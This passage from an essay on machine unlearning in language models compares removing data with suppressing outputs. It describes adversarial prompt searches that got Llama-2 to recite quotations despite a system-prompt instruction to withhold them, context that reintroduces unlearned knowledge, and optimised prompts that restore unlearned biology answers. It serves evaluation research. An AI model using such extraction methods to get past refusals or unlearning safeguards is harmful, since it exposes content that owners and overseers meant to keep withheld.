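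The experiment is very small, with five quotations, one model that is now old, and no error bars. Schwarzschild and colleagues present it as a proof of concept and call the result "really a sanity check", explaining that the model should not have forgotten anything because nobody had changed the weights. They assume from the start that a prompt can't make a model forget, then check that the ACR is consistent with this. The result is good evidence that the ACR is more robust than the completion test. It won't convince someone who thinks that a model has forgotten a text once ordinary users can't get it, because that person never claimed that the weights had changed.

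The last stage should still trouble that person a little. If forgetting means behaving like a model without the data, it matters that some messages make the prompted model reply with the quotation. Completing the argument would require running the same search on a version of Llama-2 trained without the quotation and failing to elicit it, but Schwarzschild and colleagues did not have such a model. They also found texts whose ratio stayed above 1 after attempts to unlearn them by changing the weights, so the result isn't peculiar to prompts.

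### What the word "unlearning" promises

Yoon and colleagues reach the same conclusion about prompts from a definition. They would reserve the term "machine unlearning" for methods meant to produce a model that is the same, or nearly the same, as one that never trained on the forget set. They would give other ways of making a model "forget" different names, such as suppression, editing or alignment.

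Yoon and colleagues' main reason is that the retrained reference fixes the goal in advance. Once the forget set is a definite list of documents, there is a fact about how a model trained without them would behave, even if nobody knows it. But a request to "forget Stephen King" could cover his biography, his novels, quotations from them or discussions of the film adaptations, so someone has to decide what it includes. If a model must forget that Paris is the capital of France, it is also unclear whether it may still say that the Eiffel Tower is in the capital of France. They call such goals policies and think many are worth pursuing, but they object when researchers justify a method as a way to delete content and then show only that the model stopped answering.

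By this standard, the instruction to abstain from famous quotes is a policy, because it names a kind of text rather than a list of documents. A model that followed it perfectly would withhold a famous quote the user had just pasted into the conversation, but could still recite an obscure passage it had memorised.

The dispute over the word "unlearning" affects how researchers measure forgetting. Many evaluations score how closely the model's reply resembles the true answer, for example by counting shared words, or how much probability the model assigns to that answer, and they treat a lower score as better forgetting. A refusal shares almost no words with any answer, so it can score lower than the retrained reference, as DRAGON did on the MUSE news questions. Yoon and colleagues describe a feedback loop in which methods that block answers do best on the benchmarks, so "better unlearning"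 comes to mean more reliable blocking.

The same gap is visible in the mathematics. To train a model to refuse, developers adjust the weights θ to minimise

average over (x, ỹ) of −Σₜ log p_θ(ỹₜ | x, ỹ₍<t₎),

where x is a question about the forget set, ỹ is a fixed refusal such as "I don't know", and the sum runs over the refusal's tokens. Minimising this makes the refusal more probable. The retrained model doesn't appear anywhere in the formula, so there is no reason to expect that the result will resemble it.

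A system that works through the prompt doesn't even have this much of a training goal. Yoon and colleagues describe such systems using a switch C(x). When C(x) = 1, the system alters the message x before the model processes it, and when C(x) = 0, it passes the message through unchanged. If someone removes or bypasses the switch, or if it misclassifies a message, the original behaviour can return. DRAGON fits this description well. In the famous-quotes experiment, the switch was always on because the instruction preceded every message, and the search still recovered the quotation.

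Not everyone who cares about the retrained reference wants to use the word in the same way. Triantafillou, Humayun and colleagues (2026), in *We Should Distinguish Unlearning From Untraining*, would call Yoon and colleagues' goal "untraining". They keep "unlearning" for the removal of a whole concept or behaviour, of which the forget set contains only some examples. If D is the training data, S the forget set and S_full the set of all training examples of the concept, then

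- untraining should produce a model like one trained on D without S;
- unlearning should produce a model like one trained on D without S_full.

Suppose a quotation appears on a thousand web pages and the owner of one page asks for its deletion. Untraining that page would change almost nothing, and the model could still recite the quotation. To unlearn the quotation, the company would have to make its model match one that had seen none of the thousand copies. The two vocabularies also differ on whether removing hazardous knowledge counts as unlearning. Triantafillou and colleagues treat it as a standard example, while Yoon and colleagues regard it as a policy goal that should have another name.

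The disagreement is less serious for prompts than it looks, because an instruction in the system prompt does not count as unlearning under either group's definition. Both groups compare the result with a retrained model, and Triantafillou and colleagues define this as a comparison of the two models' weights.

Other copies of a quotation in the training data matter for the ACR. If a company perfectly untrained one copy, the model would probably still have a high ratio for the quotation because of the others. Yoon and colleagues would call this a success if that one copy was the whole forget set, but Schwarzschild and colleagues would still count the quotation as memorised. For Schwarzschild and colleagues, "left in the weights" refers to a particular wording, whereas for Yoon and colleagues it refers to the influence of particular documents.

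### Skills that outlast the examples

Training data can also influence a model that retains none of its wording. Yoon and colleagues give the example of a company that trains a model without permission on reasoning traces, which are the steps another company's model wrote out when solving mathematical problems. Several providers forbid customers to use their outputs to train competing models, so the other company may later demand that the data be unlearned. Such copying is a realistic concern. *Conflict-Aware Logit Adapters for Utility-Preserving Anti-Distillation* (2026) cites earlier findings that smaller models can acquire nontrivial reasoning behaviour from such traces, and presents a way to make published traces less useful for copying.

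By the time the demand arrives, the model has become better at mathematics in general. If the company added an instruction to refuse the problems in the disputed dataset, a test on those problems would show complete forgetting, but the model could still solve new problems that it couldn't solve before the unauthorised training. Yoon and colleagues call this kind of ability a derived capability, which plausibly comes from training on the forget set and extends beyond the examples in it.

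Under their definition, an unlearned model must lack the skill if a model trained without the traces would lack it, however useful the skill is. It may keep the skill if the retrained model would have learned it from other data. To find out which case applies, Yoon and colleagues recommend testing on mathematical problems of a different kind from those in the forget set and comparing the scores with the reference.

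Triantafillou and colleagues restate a measure that makes the idea more exact. The cross-influence of a training example i on another example j is

xinf(i, j) = Pr(correct on j after training with i) − Pr(correct on j after training without i).

When i and j are the same example, this is the familiar comparison between models trained with and without a text, and it measures memorisation. A phone number can have a large influence on itself and almost none on anything else, because the model needs that record only to recite the number. Reasoning traces, by contrast, may together improve the model's answers to thousands of other problems, even if it can't reproduce a single trace. The ACR would miss this influence because it only measures whether a prompt can elicit an exact text.

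A prompt can't easily remove this kind of influence. An instruction to refuse the listed problems leaves the skill in place, and an instruction to be bad at mathematics would also suppress what the model had learned legitimately.

The example applies less well to memorised passages. A novelist who objects to a chatbot reciting her book may not mind that the model writes slightly better dialogue because of it. Yoon and colleagues accept that withholding answers is often sufficient when the goal is only to control outputs. Their example shows that refusing to answer is different from removing the influence of the content. Someone who asks for deletion needs that influence removed only if she objects to the company benefiting from her work as well as to the copying.

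### When nobody has the retrained model

This standard may seem useless in practice, because the retrained reference hardly ever exists and so nobody can check whether the standard has been met. For the famous-quotes experiment, someone would have had to find every copy of the quotations in Llama-2's training data, delete them and train the model again. Only Meta could have done that, and the expense would have been absurd for five quotations.

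Yoon, Jun and No (2026) answer that a definition can be right even if it is hard to apply. In the slides that accompany their paper, *The Term “Machine Unlearning” Is Overused in LLMs*, they concede that retraining is costly and that nobody can check indistinguishability directly, but they don't think this entitles researchers to use "unlearning" for something easier. They say researchers who can't retrain should compare their model with the best available stand-in for a retrained model and state what it approximates, or else claim only that they have suppressed the content. The stand-in could be a copy that went through the same fine-tuning without the forget set, a smaller model trained from scratch without it, or a checkpoint saved before the forget set entered training.

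Researchers do build such references. *Forgetting-MarI* (2025), whose experiments include making GPT-2 forget Harry Potter text, uses a model fine-tuned only on the data to be kept as its reference. *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* (2025) goes further and uses full retraining as its gold standard, in experiments on forgetting Korean and forgetting multiplication and division.

Famous quotations are close to the worst case for all of these stand-ins. They occur all over the web, so a checkpoint from before the model encountered them would be too early in training for a useful comparison. Repeating only the fine-tuning would leave the copies from the original training in place. A smaller model would memorise less anyway, as Schwarzschild and colleagues found when they compared Pythia models of four sizes, so the comparison would mix the effect of size with that of the missing text. Yoon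 and colleagues can still deny that the instruction is unlearning, because they only need to know that the weights are unchanged. But their verdict then rests on a definition, so no measurement of the chatbot's behaviour could overturn it.

Alkhatib, Xiao and Tay (2026) argue in *Risk-Aware Output Control Should be the Focus of Machine Unlearning* that the retrained model is the wrong goal even when it is available. They say a person should prefer a model that trained on her data but is certified not to reveal private information about her over one that never trained on her data but may still reveal such information.

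One of their arguments is that similar weights don't guarantee similar behaviour. In the toy model f(x) = a·b·x, changing b by a small amount δ changes the output by |a·δ·x|, which can be enormous if a is large. This is correct, but it does little damage to Yoon and colleagues, who allow the distance to be measured on behaviour. It also doesn't apply to the (ε, δ) definition borrowed from differential privacy, where δ is a small probability and not a change in a weight. That definition compares the probabilities of sets of models, and the models that recite a given passage form such a set. A method that satisfies it therefore guarantees that

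Pr(unlearned model recites) ≤ e^ε · Pr(retrained model recites) + δ.

Certified indistinguishability guarantees that a model's outputs will be close to those of a model retrained without the deleted copy of a passage, so Alkhatib and colleagues go too far when they write that even this certification implies no guarantee about outputs. They are right that the guarantee is only as good as the retrained model, which may still recite the passage from other copies in its training data. In that case, a refusal would better serve a publisher who wants the recitation to stop.

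They also point out that a company can fake the evidence. Earlier research showed how to construct a training log that leaves out the disputed data but produces the same weights as a model trained on it. This is a serious problem for any inspector who relies on the company's account of its training. The ACR has an advantage here, because an inspector with access to the model can run a short prompt and see the text appear without trusting any records.

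In place of the reference, Alkhatib and colleagues want statistical guarantees about outputs, such as a limit on how often a model leaks private information. Their main example is conformal prediction, in which a company runs its model on calibration examples, uses the results to set a cut-off, and obtains a bound on the error rate for new cases. The bound holds however the data is distributed, but it requires the new cases to be exchangeable with the calibration examples, which roughly means that they come from the same source. Ordinary customers' questions might meet this condition, but the tokens from a MINIPROMPT search would not, because the program selects them for making the model output the text. Llama-2 with its instruction to abstain could satisfy a 99% guarantee on ordinary questions and still output the quotation for anyone who runs the search.

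## The view that removal and suppression are separate goals

A third view treats removal and suppression as separate goals, neither of which can substitute for the other. The first two views each handle some cases badly. If only behaviour counts, a company that trained on someone's records without asking can remedy this by instructing its chatbot not to disclose them. The view that only the weights count lets a company satisfy a publisher by retraining, even if the new chatbot still reproduces the passage. On the third view, anyone who wants something forgotten should say which of the two goals they mean.

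Bogen and colleagues, a group of more than thirty computer scientists and legal scholars, make the main case for this view. They think that using one word for both goals has misled people about what unlearning can do for legal compliance. One of the group, Seth Neel, also helped to invent in-context unlearning.

### What each goal leaves undone

Engineers can remove only what they can identify in the training data, such as a file, a photograph or every page from one website. Much of what a model can do comes from patterns it learned across many examples, which Bogen and colleagues call latent information. Engineers can't delete a pattern such as the general look of Spider-Man from a dataset, because no single example contains it. Suppression can at least target the pattern, since a filter can block pictures that resemble Spider-Man however the model learned to draw them.

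Developers also have to plan for removal early. Some schemes make retraining without the data cheaper, but only if developers adopt them before training begins, so they can't be used on a finished model such as Meta's Llama 3 405B. Developers can add suppression later by changing the model or the system around it. Bogen and colleagues mention system prompts in a footnote as one way to suppress outputs, and call such mechanisms generally imprecise.

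Suppression doesn't help someone who objects to the use of her data rather than its disclosure. Suppose a company trained a model on a patient's forum posts without her consent. If it tells the model never to mention her, it still has a product built partly from her posts. Bogen and colleagues say suppression may not be a relevant remedy here. Removal might be enough by itself, even if the model can still infer things about her from data that other people agreed to share.

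Removal, in turn, doesn't necessarily stop an output. CommonCanvas is an image generator trained only on Creative Commons-licensed pictures. Its training data contained no unlicensed copyrighted images of Mickey Mouse, but it still drew a recognisable Mickey on request because the data included people's own photographs of the character. Deleting more pictures might have prevented this, but it is hard to know how much to delete. A developer who deletes the official images of Spider-Man still has photographs of people in Halloween costumes, but deleting everything about comics, spiders and the colours red and blue would remove far more than she intended.

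Bogen and colleagues' phone-number example is less convincing. They point out that a model could output a particular number after its developer had deleted every copy, because it would still have learned the format of phone numbers. But a model that had learned only the format would produce a given seven-digit number about once in ten million tries, and the user couldn't tell that it was the right one. A long passage is even less likely to reappear by chance. If a retrained model reproduces one, its remaining data or the prompt must have helped.

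The two goals can also conflict, because hiding something often requires keeping a record of it. Facebook once asked people to upload the intimate images they wanted taken down, so that it could find other copies.

### How removed material comes back

When a retrained model can still complete deleted text, the simplest explanation is that the developer didn't delete enough. The models that Liu and colleagues retrained could still complete some deleted sequences, including famous quotations, partly because near-copies remained in the training data.

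They then tested whether a model could learn a text from damaged copies alone. They took a recent social media post of roughly 1,000 characters and made 2,000 copies, replacing about half the tokens in each at random. After fine-tuning on these copies, even a model with half a billion parameters could complete the post word for word. A company could therefore delete every intact copy of a quotation, retrain from scratch, and still have a chatbot that recites it.

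Material can also return when a user supplies it. Shumailov, Hayes and colleagues (2024), in *UnUnlearning*, describe how a model can regain removed knowledge through its prompt. Let M be the original model, M̂ the model after unlearning, and x a query about the removed material. Their claim is that for some added context c,

M̂(c + x) ≈ M(x).

They illustrate it with a model that knows six features (ears, eyes, a tail, big, striped, gallops) and three animals:

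- a cat has ears, eyes and a tail;
- a tiger is a cat that is big and striped;
- a zebra is big and striped, and gallops.

Even if the developer completely removes the concept of a tiger, the model still needs "big" and "striped" to describe zebras, and it retains the concept of a cat. A user can write that a "T" is a big, striped cat and ask questions about Ts, which the model can answer much as it once answered questions about tigers. Better unlearning would not prevent this, because a model that had never been trained on tigers could do the same. Removing the features as well would prevent it, but the model would then lose the concept of a zebra too.

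Shumailov and colleagues conclude that developers who want to prevent a particular use also need filters. They support this with reasoning and examples rather than an experiment, and they apply it only to content regulation, not privacy. Their argument also has little bearing on memorised passages. A short definition is enough to reintroduce the concept of a tiger, but a user can hardly specify a paragraph of a novel without supplying most of its words, and words she supplies herself haven't been extracted from the model. Reintroducing content through the prompt matters much more for dangerous know-how, where a model may work out the rest from a few hints.

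Sometimes the user doesn't need to supply anything, because the model can infer the missing fact from others it has kept. Suppose it knows that Dora is Ana's mother, that Ana is Ben's mother, and that Dora is Ben's grandmother. A developer removes only the third fact. The model can still derive it:

mother(Dora, Ana) and mother(Ana, Ben) ⟹ grandmother(Dora, Ben).

*Evaluating Deep Unlearning in Large Language Models* (2024) classes this kind of unlearning as superficial. It calls unlearning "deep" only if the target fact can't be deduced from the facts the model retains, using a given set of rules. To achieve that here, the developer would also have to remove one of the other two facts, which nobody had asked to have removed.

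Current methods often fail in this way. *Leak-Resistant Unlearning* (2026) reports that supposedly unlearned facts leaked through other chains of reasoning, and that multi-step questions sometimes recovered them more easily than direct ones. *Making LLMs Truly Forget* (2026) points out that TOFU and MUSE don't test whether a model can reconstruct the target from related knowledge, so a good score on either doesn't rule out such leaks.

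Bogen and colleagues describe a privacy case in which a company retrains its model without one person's data. A user then gives the model that person's address and demographic details, and the model infers a health condition from what it learned about similar people. The company has already removed everything it held about this person, so only suppression can help.

### A prompt until the next model

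A company that accepts both goals can pursue them at different times. Pawelczyk and colleagues would use their prompt this way, as a patch until the next model, and they see it as a complement to methods that change the weights. Because each retraining is expensive, a company would probably collect deletion requests and handle many at once. A prompt can take effect the same day, which matters when the law sets a deadline, as California's does.

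This modest argument for prompts is mostly a good one, since it doesn't require the prompt to remove anything. But it assumes the company will retrain without the data, because otherwise the next model will learn it again. A firm that rents access to another company's model can't retrain it this way, so its prompt may become a permanent patch.

The patch also gets harder to maintain as requests accumulate, because the label-flipping prompt has to include every record awaiting deletion. Pawelczyk and colleagues say its current design makes larger deletion requests infeasible, and a chatbot with millions of users could easily receive more requests than the prompt can hold. An instruction not to quote a novel, however, is short no matter how long the novel is, so the patch suits publishers better than private individuals.

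It may also be a mistake to drop the prompt when the new model arrives. If a private record appeared only once in the training data, retraining without it should stop the model from reciting it. But a retrained model might still complete a famous quotation from near-copies in the training data, as Liu and colleagues' models did. The company would have to test the new model without the prompt, and might find that the prompt was still necessary.

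### Sorting methods by what they are for

Surveys of unlearning often classify methods by where they intervene. *Unlearning in LLMs* (2026), for example, distinguishes methods that work on the data, the architecture or the parameters, and puts prompt-based interventions in a hybrid class. This classification is useful to engineers, but someone who has asked for deletion can't tell from it whether the content will be removed or only suppressed.

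Ren and colleagues therefore classify methods by their intended goal. Their removal class includes gradient ascent and model editing, which rewrites specific facts in the weights.

But a method intended for removal may not achieve it. Yoon and colleagues also sort methods by their primary aim, yet they class gradient ascent as suppression, because it makes chosen outputs less likely, and they describe editing as overwriting behaviour. Shankar and colleagues judge methods by results, on three levels:

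- With behavioural suppression, the model no longer produces the content under ordinary prompting.
- With representation-level attenuation, the content has a weaker influence on the model's internal representations, but an attacker may still recover part of it.
- With true forgetting, the model is equivalent to one retrained without the data.

Yoon and colleagues put most gradient-based methods on the lowest level, and none of the methods they review reaches the highest. So a company that picked gradient ascent from Ren and colleagues' removal class might achieve only suppression. Yoon and colleagues' advice to check which guarantee a paper claims, and which reference model was used to test it, is more useful than any of these labels.

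The surveys also disagree about which goal suits which purpose. Ren and colleagues suggest that data protection law may demand removal, while suppression may be enough for hazardous knowledge. Shankar and colleagues require true forgetting for hazardous knowledge, only attenuation for personal data, and suppression for copyrighted text. They differ because Ren and colleagues start from what the law or the application requires, and Shankar and colleagues from what an attacker can do. Someone looking for weapons knowledge may have the model's weights and could try to extract anything left in them, while someone trying to show that a chatbot copies a book only needs to prompt it. The purpose of a request is therefore not enough to determine which goal it calls for.

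### Does separating the goals settle the dispute?

Treating removal and suppression as separate goals settles part of the dispute. If companies have to state which goal they claim to have met, a system prompt can support a claim of suppression but never one of removal. The inspector whom Schwarzschild and colleagues worry about would then know that a polite refusal is not evidence of removal. Supporters of the first two views could accept this and still disagree about which goal a particular duty requires.

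Bogen and colleagues think the answer depends on the details of each area of law, and that general claims about unlearning and policy are likely to be wrong. But they suggest that in many cases suppression is what the interested parties really care about. This is plausible for publishers who want a chatbot to stop reciting their books, but less so for people who never agreed to the training. Bogen and colleagues also say that removal may be necessary for illegal material such as images of child abuse.

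Few deletion requests specify removal or suppression, however. In an ordinary database, deleting a record also stops it from appearing, so people who ask a company to delete their data have had no reason to choose between them. If the company chooses for them, it has an obvious incentive to suppress the data with a prompt. The view therefore needs a default for such requests, but Bogen and colleagues offer only a general standard of reasonable effort. They imagine a judge who expects a company to do its best both to remove specific data and to suppress related outputs, but who doesn't impose a massive fine if the model still produces something similar.

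The argument about machine-chosen prompts, like those that got famous quotations out of Llama-2, also continues, but as an argument about what counts as suppression. Bogen and colleagues say that whether a method is adequate may depend on whether exposing the content takes unusual, adversarial use. In privacy cases, they expect the test to include how hard the information is to extract.

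## Whether an optimised prompt finds stored text or supplies it

Schwarzschild and colleagues used a search to get a quotation out of Llama-2 despite an instruction to withhold it, and concluded that the weights still held the quotation. A sceptic can object that the search may have supplied it. A search that tries thousands of token strings and keeps whichever brings the model closest to a chosen sentence might be able to make the model output any sentence. Recovering the quotation would then show how powerful the search is, but not what the model had memorised.

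Schwarzschild and colleagues concede that optimised prompts can elicit any output, including text that was never in the training data. But they argue that if a prompt much shorter than the text is enough to elicit it, the rest must have come from the model.

### What two tokens can carry

A rough calculation illustrates the reply. Llama-2 has a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, so choosing one token conveys at most log₂ 32,000 ≈ 15 bits, where a bit is the answer to one yes-or-no question. The two tokens that first elicited the "Imperfection is beauty" quotation therefore carried at most

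2 × log₂ 32,000 ≈ 30 bits.

There are about a billion two-token strings, and under greedy decoding each one leads to a single reply. Adding two tokens to a prompt can therefore produce at most about a billion different replies, however good the search is.

The quotation has 110 characters, or some 25 tokens. Using a language model as a compression program gives an estimate of how many bits it would take to specify the quotation to a model that had never learned it. Such a program uses few bits for tokens that the model predicts well and many for tokens it predicts badly. *LLMZip* (2023) did this with LLaMA-7B, a predecessor of Llama-2, and needed between 0.71 and 0.84 bits per character of English, or 78 to 93 bits for the quotation. Experiments by Kuratov, Arkhipov and colleagues (2025), in *Cramming 1568 Tokens into a Single Vector and Back Again*, imply a similar number. In these experiments,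 stories newer than the models took very roughly 3 to 4 bits per token, or 75 to 100 bits for 25 tokens. Both estimates come from long texts, in which earlier sentences help to predict later ones, so a quotation on its own would probably need more bits.

Suppose specifying the quotation takes 80 bits. The quotation is then like one of 2⁸⁰ equally plausible sentences, and two-token prompts can produce at most 2³⁰ of them. If the model had never learned the quotation, the chance that some two-token prompt would produce it is at most 1 in 2⁵⁰, or about one in a quadrillion. With the instruction to abstain in place, the string that worked was slightly longer, but even four tokens would carry only 60 bits. On these figures, the search found the quotation in the model rather than supplying it.

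This calculation leaves out the words "Give me a famous quote", which were also in the user's message. They specify the kind of text to produce, so the added tokens only have to select one quotation from those the model has memorised. Selecting one from a million would take 20 bits, which explains how two tokens can be enough. Leaving out the request is fair only because the same words came before every target, so they don't indicate which quotation to give. The request is about six tokens long. If the experimenters had rewritten it for each quotation, the whole message could have carried around 120 bits, enough to spell out a quotation the model had never memorised.

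### When the prompt has room for the text

The same arithmetic casts doubt on the adversarial compression ratio (ACR) as a general test of memorisation. If a prompt token carries up to 15 bits and a token of unfamiliar English takes 3 or 4 bits to specify, each prompt token could in principle specify four or five tokens of text. A text that the model never learned could then have a ratio of about 4. The Imperfection quotation's ratio of at least 8 is well above this, but Schwarzschild and colleagues count any text with a ratio above 1 as memorised.

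One alternative they mention would largely solve the problem. It sets a separate threshold for each text, based on how far another language model, known not to have trained on the text, can compress it. If that model compresses a 25-token quotation to 80 bits, the threshold would be a little under 5. The averages for the five quotations tried on Llama-2 were 4.74 and 6.54, so some of them might fail.

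Three members of the same group have since used this kind of counting to challenge other researchers' tests. *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive* (Feng, Xu and colleagues, 2025) examines an attack that put 100 optimised tokens before multiple-choice biology questions. A model that had supposedly unlearned the subject then got nearly 55% of them right. The 100 tokens could carry about 1,500 bits, and specifying the right answers to 55% of some 1,300 questions, at two bits each, takes about 1,430 bits. The prompt could therefore have supplied those answers, so the attack doesn't show that the model still knew them.

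A prompt with room for the answers doesn't necessarily contain them. The attackers had optimised the prompt on fewer than ten questions, so it isn't obvious how the other answers could have got into it. Feng and colleagues tested this by training a small Llama model on the exam until it overfitted, and optimising a prompt on that copy with seven questions. They then gave the prompt to the original model, whose accuracy rose from 39.9% to 53.8%. This fits their suspicion, but the prompt may only have made the model better at picking letters. In another of their tests, an optimised prompt gave 53.9% accuracy when they scored the letter, but 26.3%, about what guessing would give, when they scored the text of the answer. Either way, their recommendation that evaluators limit how much information an attack may inject, and publish the limit, is sensible.

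Prompts made of numbers instead of tokens can hold far more information. Kuratov and colleagues trained a single input vector for each text without changing the model's weights. With one such vector, Llama-3.1-8B could output up to 1,568 tokens of a story almost perfectly. It did equally well with books that were probably in its training data and with fan fiction posted after the model's release. It could even output 792 tokens of randomly chosen words, which no model could have memorised, so the vector must have supplied them. This is a serious problem for any attempt to reduce the computation needed for the ACR by searching over "soft" prompts, as *Evaluating LLM Memorization Using Soft Token Sparsity* proposes, because the fan fiction would have a ratio of 1,568 if counted by length alone.

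### What the search managed on text it should not find

A limit on how much a prompt could supply doesn't show how much a search actually puts into one. Schwarzschild and colleagues tested this on Pythia, a family of open models with public training data. They ran the search on 100 random strings of 3 to 17 tokens, and on sentences from Associated Press articles published in November 2023, after the models were trained. It never found a prompt shorter than the target in either set. For 100 famous quotations, the search on Pythia-1.4B found a shorter prompt for 47%, and the average ratio of target length to prompt length was 1.17. Results for sentences from Wikipedia articles in the training data fell between these, and the sentences for which it found a shorter prompt were ones that appear many times online.

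The result for random strings is weaker evidence than it seems, because it was almost certain whatever the model had learned. Pythia's vocabulary has about 50,000 tokens, so there are about 50,000 times as many strings of any given length as there are shorter prompts. At most about one random string in 50,000 can therefore have a shorter prompt, and the chance of finding any among 100 strings was at most about 0.2%.

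The news sentences are a real test because, by the arithmetic above, many of them could have had ratios well above 1. The search never found such ratios, so it must leave most of a prompt's capacity unused. That is reassuring when the measure is used with this search program, but a better program might find shorter prompts for the news sentences too, which would produce more false positives at the same threshold. Random search gave slightly worse prompts than the gradient-guided search but the same overall pattern, so the pattern is unlikely to come from a quirk of the gradients. This doesn't show what a stronger search would do.

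### Eleven paraphrases that passed

News sentences are also not much like aphorisms. The paper's appendix has a closer comparison, in which Schwarzschild and colleagues had ChatGPT paraphrase the 100 famous quotations and ran the search again on Pythia-1.4B. The average ratio fell from 1.17 to 0.68, and the share above 1 fell from 47% to 11%. The drop supports their interpretation that the ACR measures memory for exact wording and not for ideas.

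The 11% pass rate is hard to reconcile with another of the paper's claims, that the search never compressed text from outside the training data, which "suggests that our method is robust against false positives". Freshly written paraphrases should be outside the training data, yet 11 of them passed. If the same share of famous quotations would have passed without being memorised, that would account for 11 of the 47 passes, or nearly a quarter. With only 100 paraphrases, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 6% to 19%.

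A more charitable explanation is that the model may have recalled the original while the prompt supplied the changes, since a paraphrase that changes only a word or two is nearly a copy. Some of the paraphrases may also have been in circulation already. Near-copies also help explain why the models that Liu and colleagues retrained could still complete deleted text. The researchers found a near-copy for every such sequence they looked up and saw no case of a model composing the text creatively.

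Pythia's training data is public, so someone could check it for near-copies of the eleven paraphrases, but the appendix reports no such check. If near-copies exist, the model had memorised something very close to the paraphrases, and the claim of no false positives holds if near-copies count as memorised. Otherwise, the ACR wrongly labels about one in ten short, quotable sentences as memorised. In both cases, a ratio slightly above 1 is poor evidence that a model has memorised that exact wording.

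### A quotation from after the training cutoff

The most direct challenge to the ACR came from Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026) in *Extractable Memorization From First Principles*. They searched for a prompt that would make Llama 2 13B produce a remark by the basketball player Jalen Brunson during the 2026 NBA Finals, long after the model was trained. The search found a 22-token prompt for the 23-token remark, a ratio of 1.05. A famous line by the hockey player Wayne Gretzky, which the model has very probably memorised, scored only 1.21.

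The Brunson prompt contained several of the remark's own words. It also had room for about 330 bits, roughly four times what an unfamiliar sentence of that length should cost, so here the prompt almost certainly supplied the text. Cooper and colleagues suggest adding a penalty to the formula for reused words:

|y| / (|x*| + λo),

where y is the target text, x* the shortest prompt found, o the number of target tokens that the prompt reuses, and λ the cost of each. They have not validated this. It would lower Brunson's ratio, perhaps to below 1, and leave Gretzky's unchanged, because that prompt shares no words with its target. But a prompt can also convey a sentence without using any of its words, so a threshold based on information seems the better remedy.

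The counterexample, Brunson's remark, may not pass the original test, which requires the model to output the target text exactly under greedy decoding. Cooper and colleagues required only that the target's tokens have a geometric mean probability of at least 0.9. For the remark's 23 tokens, this guarantees only a 0.9²³ ≈ 9% chance of producing the whole remark by random sampling.

They loosened it because the published code was unreliable. The code judges success by feeding in the target text and checking whether the right token ranks first at each position, rather than by letting the model write. The two methods should agree, but the search stops at the first success, often when the right token is barely ahead, and tiny numerical differences can then change the reply. In 11 of 16 runs on two Llama 2 models, prompts that the code marked as successful did not reproduce the target. Cooper and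 colleagues don't claim that the 2024 figures contain this error. The error can't explain the Imperfection quotation, since Schwarzschild and colleagues print the reply in which Llama-2 gives the quotation in full, but it leaves some doubt about the averages.

Feng and colleagues had advised evaluators to treat a positive ACR result as a strong sign that the information is in the model, and a negative result as inconclusive. Given the Brunson example, evaluators can safely treat a positive result that way only when the ratio is well above 1.

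### Comparing with text the model cannot have memorised

Several newer measures try to account for what a model could produce without having memorised it. *A Prior-Aware Metric for Efficiently Distinguishing Memorization from Generalization* describes it as unclear whether the ACR can separate memorised text from text that is merely common. Its own measure requires an ending s to be likely after its original opening p, and also much more likely than after other openings:

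P(s | p) > m and P(s | p) / P(s) > n,

where m and n are chosen thresholds and P(s) is the average probability of s after openings drawn at random from the training data. Between 55% and 90% of the sequences that earlier tests would have called memorised failed this one. The paper doesn't apply it to searched prompts, however. *Understanding the Interplay between Memorization and Learning in Large Language Models* (2025) instead gives each string its own threshold, based on how well a model would recall the string after learning from the rest of the data. A fixed threshold, it points out, would label "Good morning" as memorised.

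Cooper and colleagues propose a more general remedy, which works with any score, including the ACR. The tester runs the same procedure on N control texts that the model cannot have seen and that match the suspected text in source, format and length. The p-value of a text s is then

p(s) = (1 + number of controls that score at least as high as s) / (N + 1),

and the tester calls s memorised only if p(s) is no greater than a chosen false-positive rate. If an unmemorised text would score like one more control, the procedure wrongly accuses it no more often than that rate. For instance, with the 100 paraphrases as controls and a rate of 5%, a famous quotation would have to beat the fifth-highest ratio among the paraphrases. Since eleven paraphrases scored above 1, the threshold would have to be above 1 too.

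Such controls matter most for short texts. Cooper and colleagues gave OLMo 2 32B, an open model, the openings of 5,000 Wikipedia passages from its training data and, as controls, 5,000 newer ones. With 10-token endings, it completed 7.54% of the older passages, but the controls implied a false-positive rate of 1.84%, about 24% of the apparent extraction. With 50-token endings, it completed 0.74% of the older passages, and the implied false-positive rate fell to 0.04%. Famous quotations are usually much closer to 10 tokens than to 50. This matters because litigants want to use such results. Cooper (2026), in *Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright*, says that current and prospective plaintiffs had asked him about a paper whose main measure, in his view, counts matches far too short to be valid evidence.

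For long texts, controls can reveal memorisation that no attacker could exploit. Cooper and colleagues used probabilistic extraction, a random-sampling approach from Hayes and colleagues, to compute how likely Llama 3.1 70B was to output passages throughout *The Da Vinci Code*. Their control was a later novel by the same author. Passages covering 68.5% of *The Da Vinci Code* were more probable than anything in the later novel's own prose, but only 12.3% of the book was likely to come out word for word within 100,000 tries. Some of the remaining passages were so improbable that producing them would take longer than the age of the universe, yet they still count as memorised because comparable new prose was even less probable.

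This measure prompts the model with the openings of passages, so an instruction to refuse could defeat it, as it defeats the completion test. A natural fix is to combine the two approaches by searching for prompts as the ACR does and running the same search on controls.

Nobody did this in the famous-quotes experiment. As Cooper and colleagues point out, the 2024 controls were run only on Pythia, not on Llama-2-7B-chat, and didn't resemble famous quotations. Even if the five quotations tried under the instruction were a random sample, five passes out of five would fit a true rate as low as 55%, and these results are weak evidence about less famous passages.

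A better experiment would use a hundred quotations first said after Llama-2's training, with the same request and the same instruction to abstain, and compare how many added tokens the search needs for these and for old quotations. If the new quotations needed twenty and the old ones five, the sceptic's objection would fail for the instructed model as well. If the new ones needed only six, the averages from 2024 would be almost worthless as evidence of memorisation.

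## What happens inside the model while it withholds an answer

Searching for prompts tests a model from the outside, but anyone who has the weights can also record the numbers the model computes while refusing and look for the withheld answer among them. Discussions of this research often conflate three claims about the answer: that it is in the weights, that it is active while the model refuses, and that an observer can read it out. Deleting the prompt establishes the first claim without any look inside the model, because the answer comes back. But the answer may not be active during the refusal, since most facts in the weights play no part in a given reply, and if it is active, it may be in a form that no available tool can decode.

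### The logit lens

A chat model processes text in layers, of which Llama-2-7B has 32. For each token it keeps a long list of numbers called a hidden state, and each layer adds something to it. After the last layer, the model normalises the hidden state and multiplies it by an "unembedding" matrix, which gives a score for every token in the vocabulary. It then converts the scores into probabilities. The logit lens, which a blogger writing as nostalgebraist introduced in 2020, applies this final step to an earlier layer:

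logitlens(h_l) = Softmax(LN(h_l) · W_u).

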